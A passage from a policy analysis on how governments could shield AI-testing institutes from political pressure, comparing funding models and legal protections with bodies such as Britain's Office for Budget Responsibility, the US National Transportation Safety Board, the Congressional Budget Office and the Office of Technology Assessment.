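Yearly budgets slow hiring and let politicians punish an institute soon after an unwelcome report. The broader House draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years and let the institute keep unspent money after each year ends. It would also let the institute charge fees to large frontier developers and licensed auditors, and keep the income in its own fund without waiting for Congress to vote on it.

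Fees would protect an institute better than the authorisation, which would still depend on yearly decisions in Congress. But a fund outside the ordinary budget also weakens Congress's ability to correct an institute that wastes money or serves the companies that pay for it. The draft limits the fees to the cost of the work and requires the institute to set them by formal rule, which would make private bargaining harder.

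Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called on lawmakers to ensure that the institute had "sufficient resources and authority", according to MacKenzie. The broader draft provides generous funding but sets an expiry date after only three years, which could discourage a specialist considering a four-year job.

### An arm's-length body and the British promise

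An arm's-length institute would have its own board and management, which would protect it from sudden changes of mission as well as from changes of director. The AI bill that Britain once planned would reportedly have created such a body.

The Commons business committee's argument for backing voluntary testing with a law may revive the idea of an independent institute, but such a law would not automatically create one. Parliament could give testers a right of access to models while leaving them in the Cabinet Office, or it could set up an independent institute that still had to ask companies for access.

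British law would allow strong protection for an AI institute. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for British budgets, has been a statutory body since 2011, and the chancellor needs a Commons committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its leaders. An AI institute could be set up the same way, with the science or business committee giving consent.

A government can still bypass a protected body. In September 2022, ministers announced large tax cuts without asking the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility for a forecast, although its leaders had offered one. Parliament passed a law in 2024 to stop this from happening again. An independent AI institute would need a similar right to be consulted, or ministers could take advice from somebody else. A later Parliament could also repeal the institute's protection, and a government with a secure majority could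 do this fairly easily.

### An accident investigator and a budget office

The US National Transportation Safety Board is one example of an agency with such protections. It investigates plane crashes and other accidents and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. Congress placed it in the Transportation Department in 1967, then separated it under a 1974 law so that it could criticise the department freely. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

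The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings and has a right to wreckage and records, while AI testers have no comparable right of access. The public also wants an explanation after a crash, so a politician who blocked one would suffer politically. These advantages have probably protected the board's work more than its members' legal protection from dismissal has. Trump removed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, even though the law allowed dismissal only for cause, and the remaining members continued the board's work.

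That law now looks even weaker. The board mainly investigates, but it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, and the Supreme Court counts judging cases as executive power. The board also needs a quorum, a minimum number of members, to make formal decisions. This stops one person from deciding alone, but a president could block all formal decisions by leaving enough seats empty.

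The Congressional Budget Office, founded in 1974, estimates what proposed laws would cost. It belongs to Congress, so the president can't dismiss its director. The leaders of the two chambers appoint the director for four years, and either chamber can remove the director by a vote, though neither did in the office's first 50 years. In 2017 some House Republicans, angry about its estimates, tried to abolish 89 of its jobs, but the House rejected the plan by a large majority. Both parties need credible numbers when they are in opposition, which gives each a reason to leave the office alone.

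A founding statute would protect the US institute from a commerce secretary, but not from the congressional committees that write its budget. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science. A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995, and it closed that year, although Congress never repealed the law that created it.

Congress would be a poor place for a testing body, although putting one there would free it from presidential control. The body could not enforce rules, and it would be further from the weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies whose knowledge the testers need. Companies might also hesitate to share unreleased models with an office that answers to hundreds of politicians.

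### What distance from ministers costs

An institute that ministers can't direct is more likely to publish an awkward result, but it may find it harder to get access to models, work quickly and be heard. Britain regained early access to American models in October 2026 after its AI minister lobbied for it. The head of an independent board would have had less to offer Washington. British and American testers also published their findings on Kimi K3 within a week of its release, which would have been difficult if a board had needed to meet first.

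Closeness has its own drawbacks, including the risk of more pauses in publishing and companies' fear that regulators will see what they share. The House draft addresses that fear by barring any American government, federal or local, from using company-supplied information to regulate the related activity. This would help the institute get models, but if a test revealed a serious danger, the results might be of little use to the officials responsible for preventing it.

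Most governments would probably do better to keep the testers close to ministers and protect their findings than to move the whole institute further away. A career deputy, a publication deadline and a right to report directly to legislators would all leave ministers free to choose the director. In the United States, these measures are also more likely than a ban on dismissal to survive a court challenge. If a president fired a director over an unfavorable report, the report would still be published.
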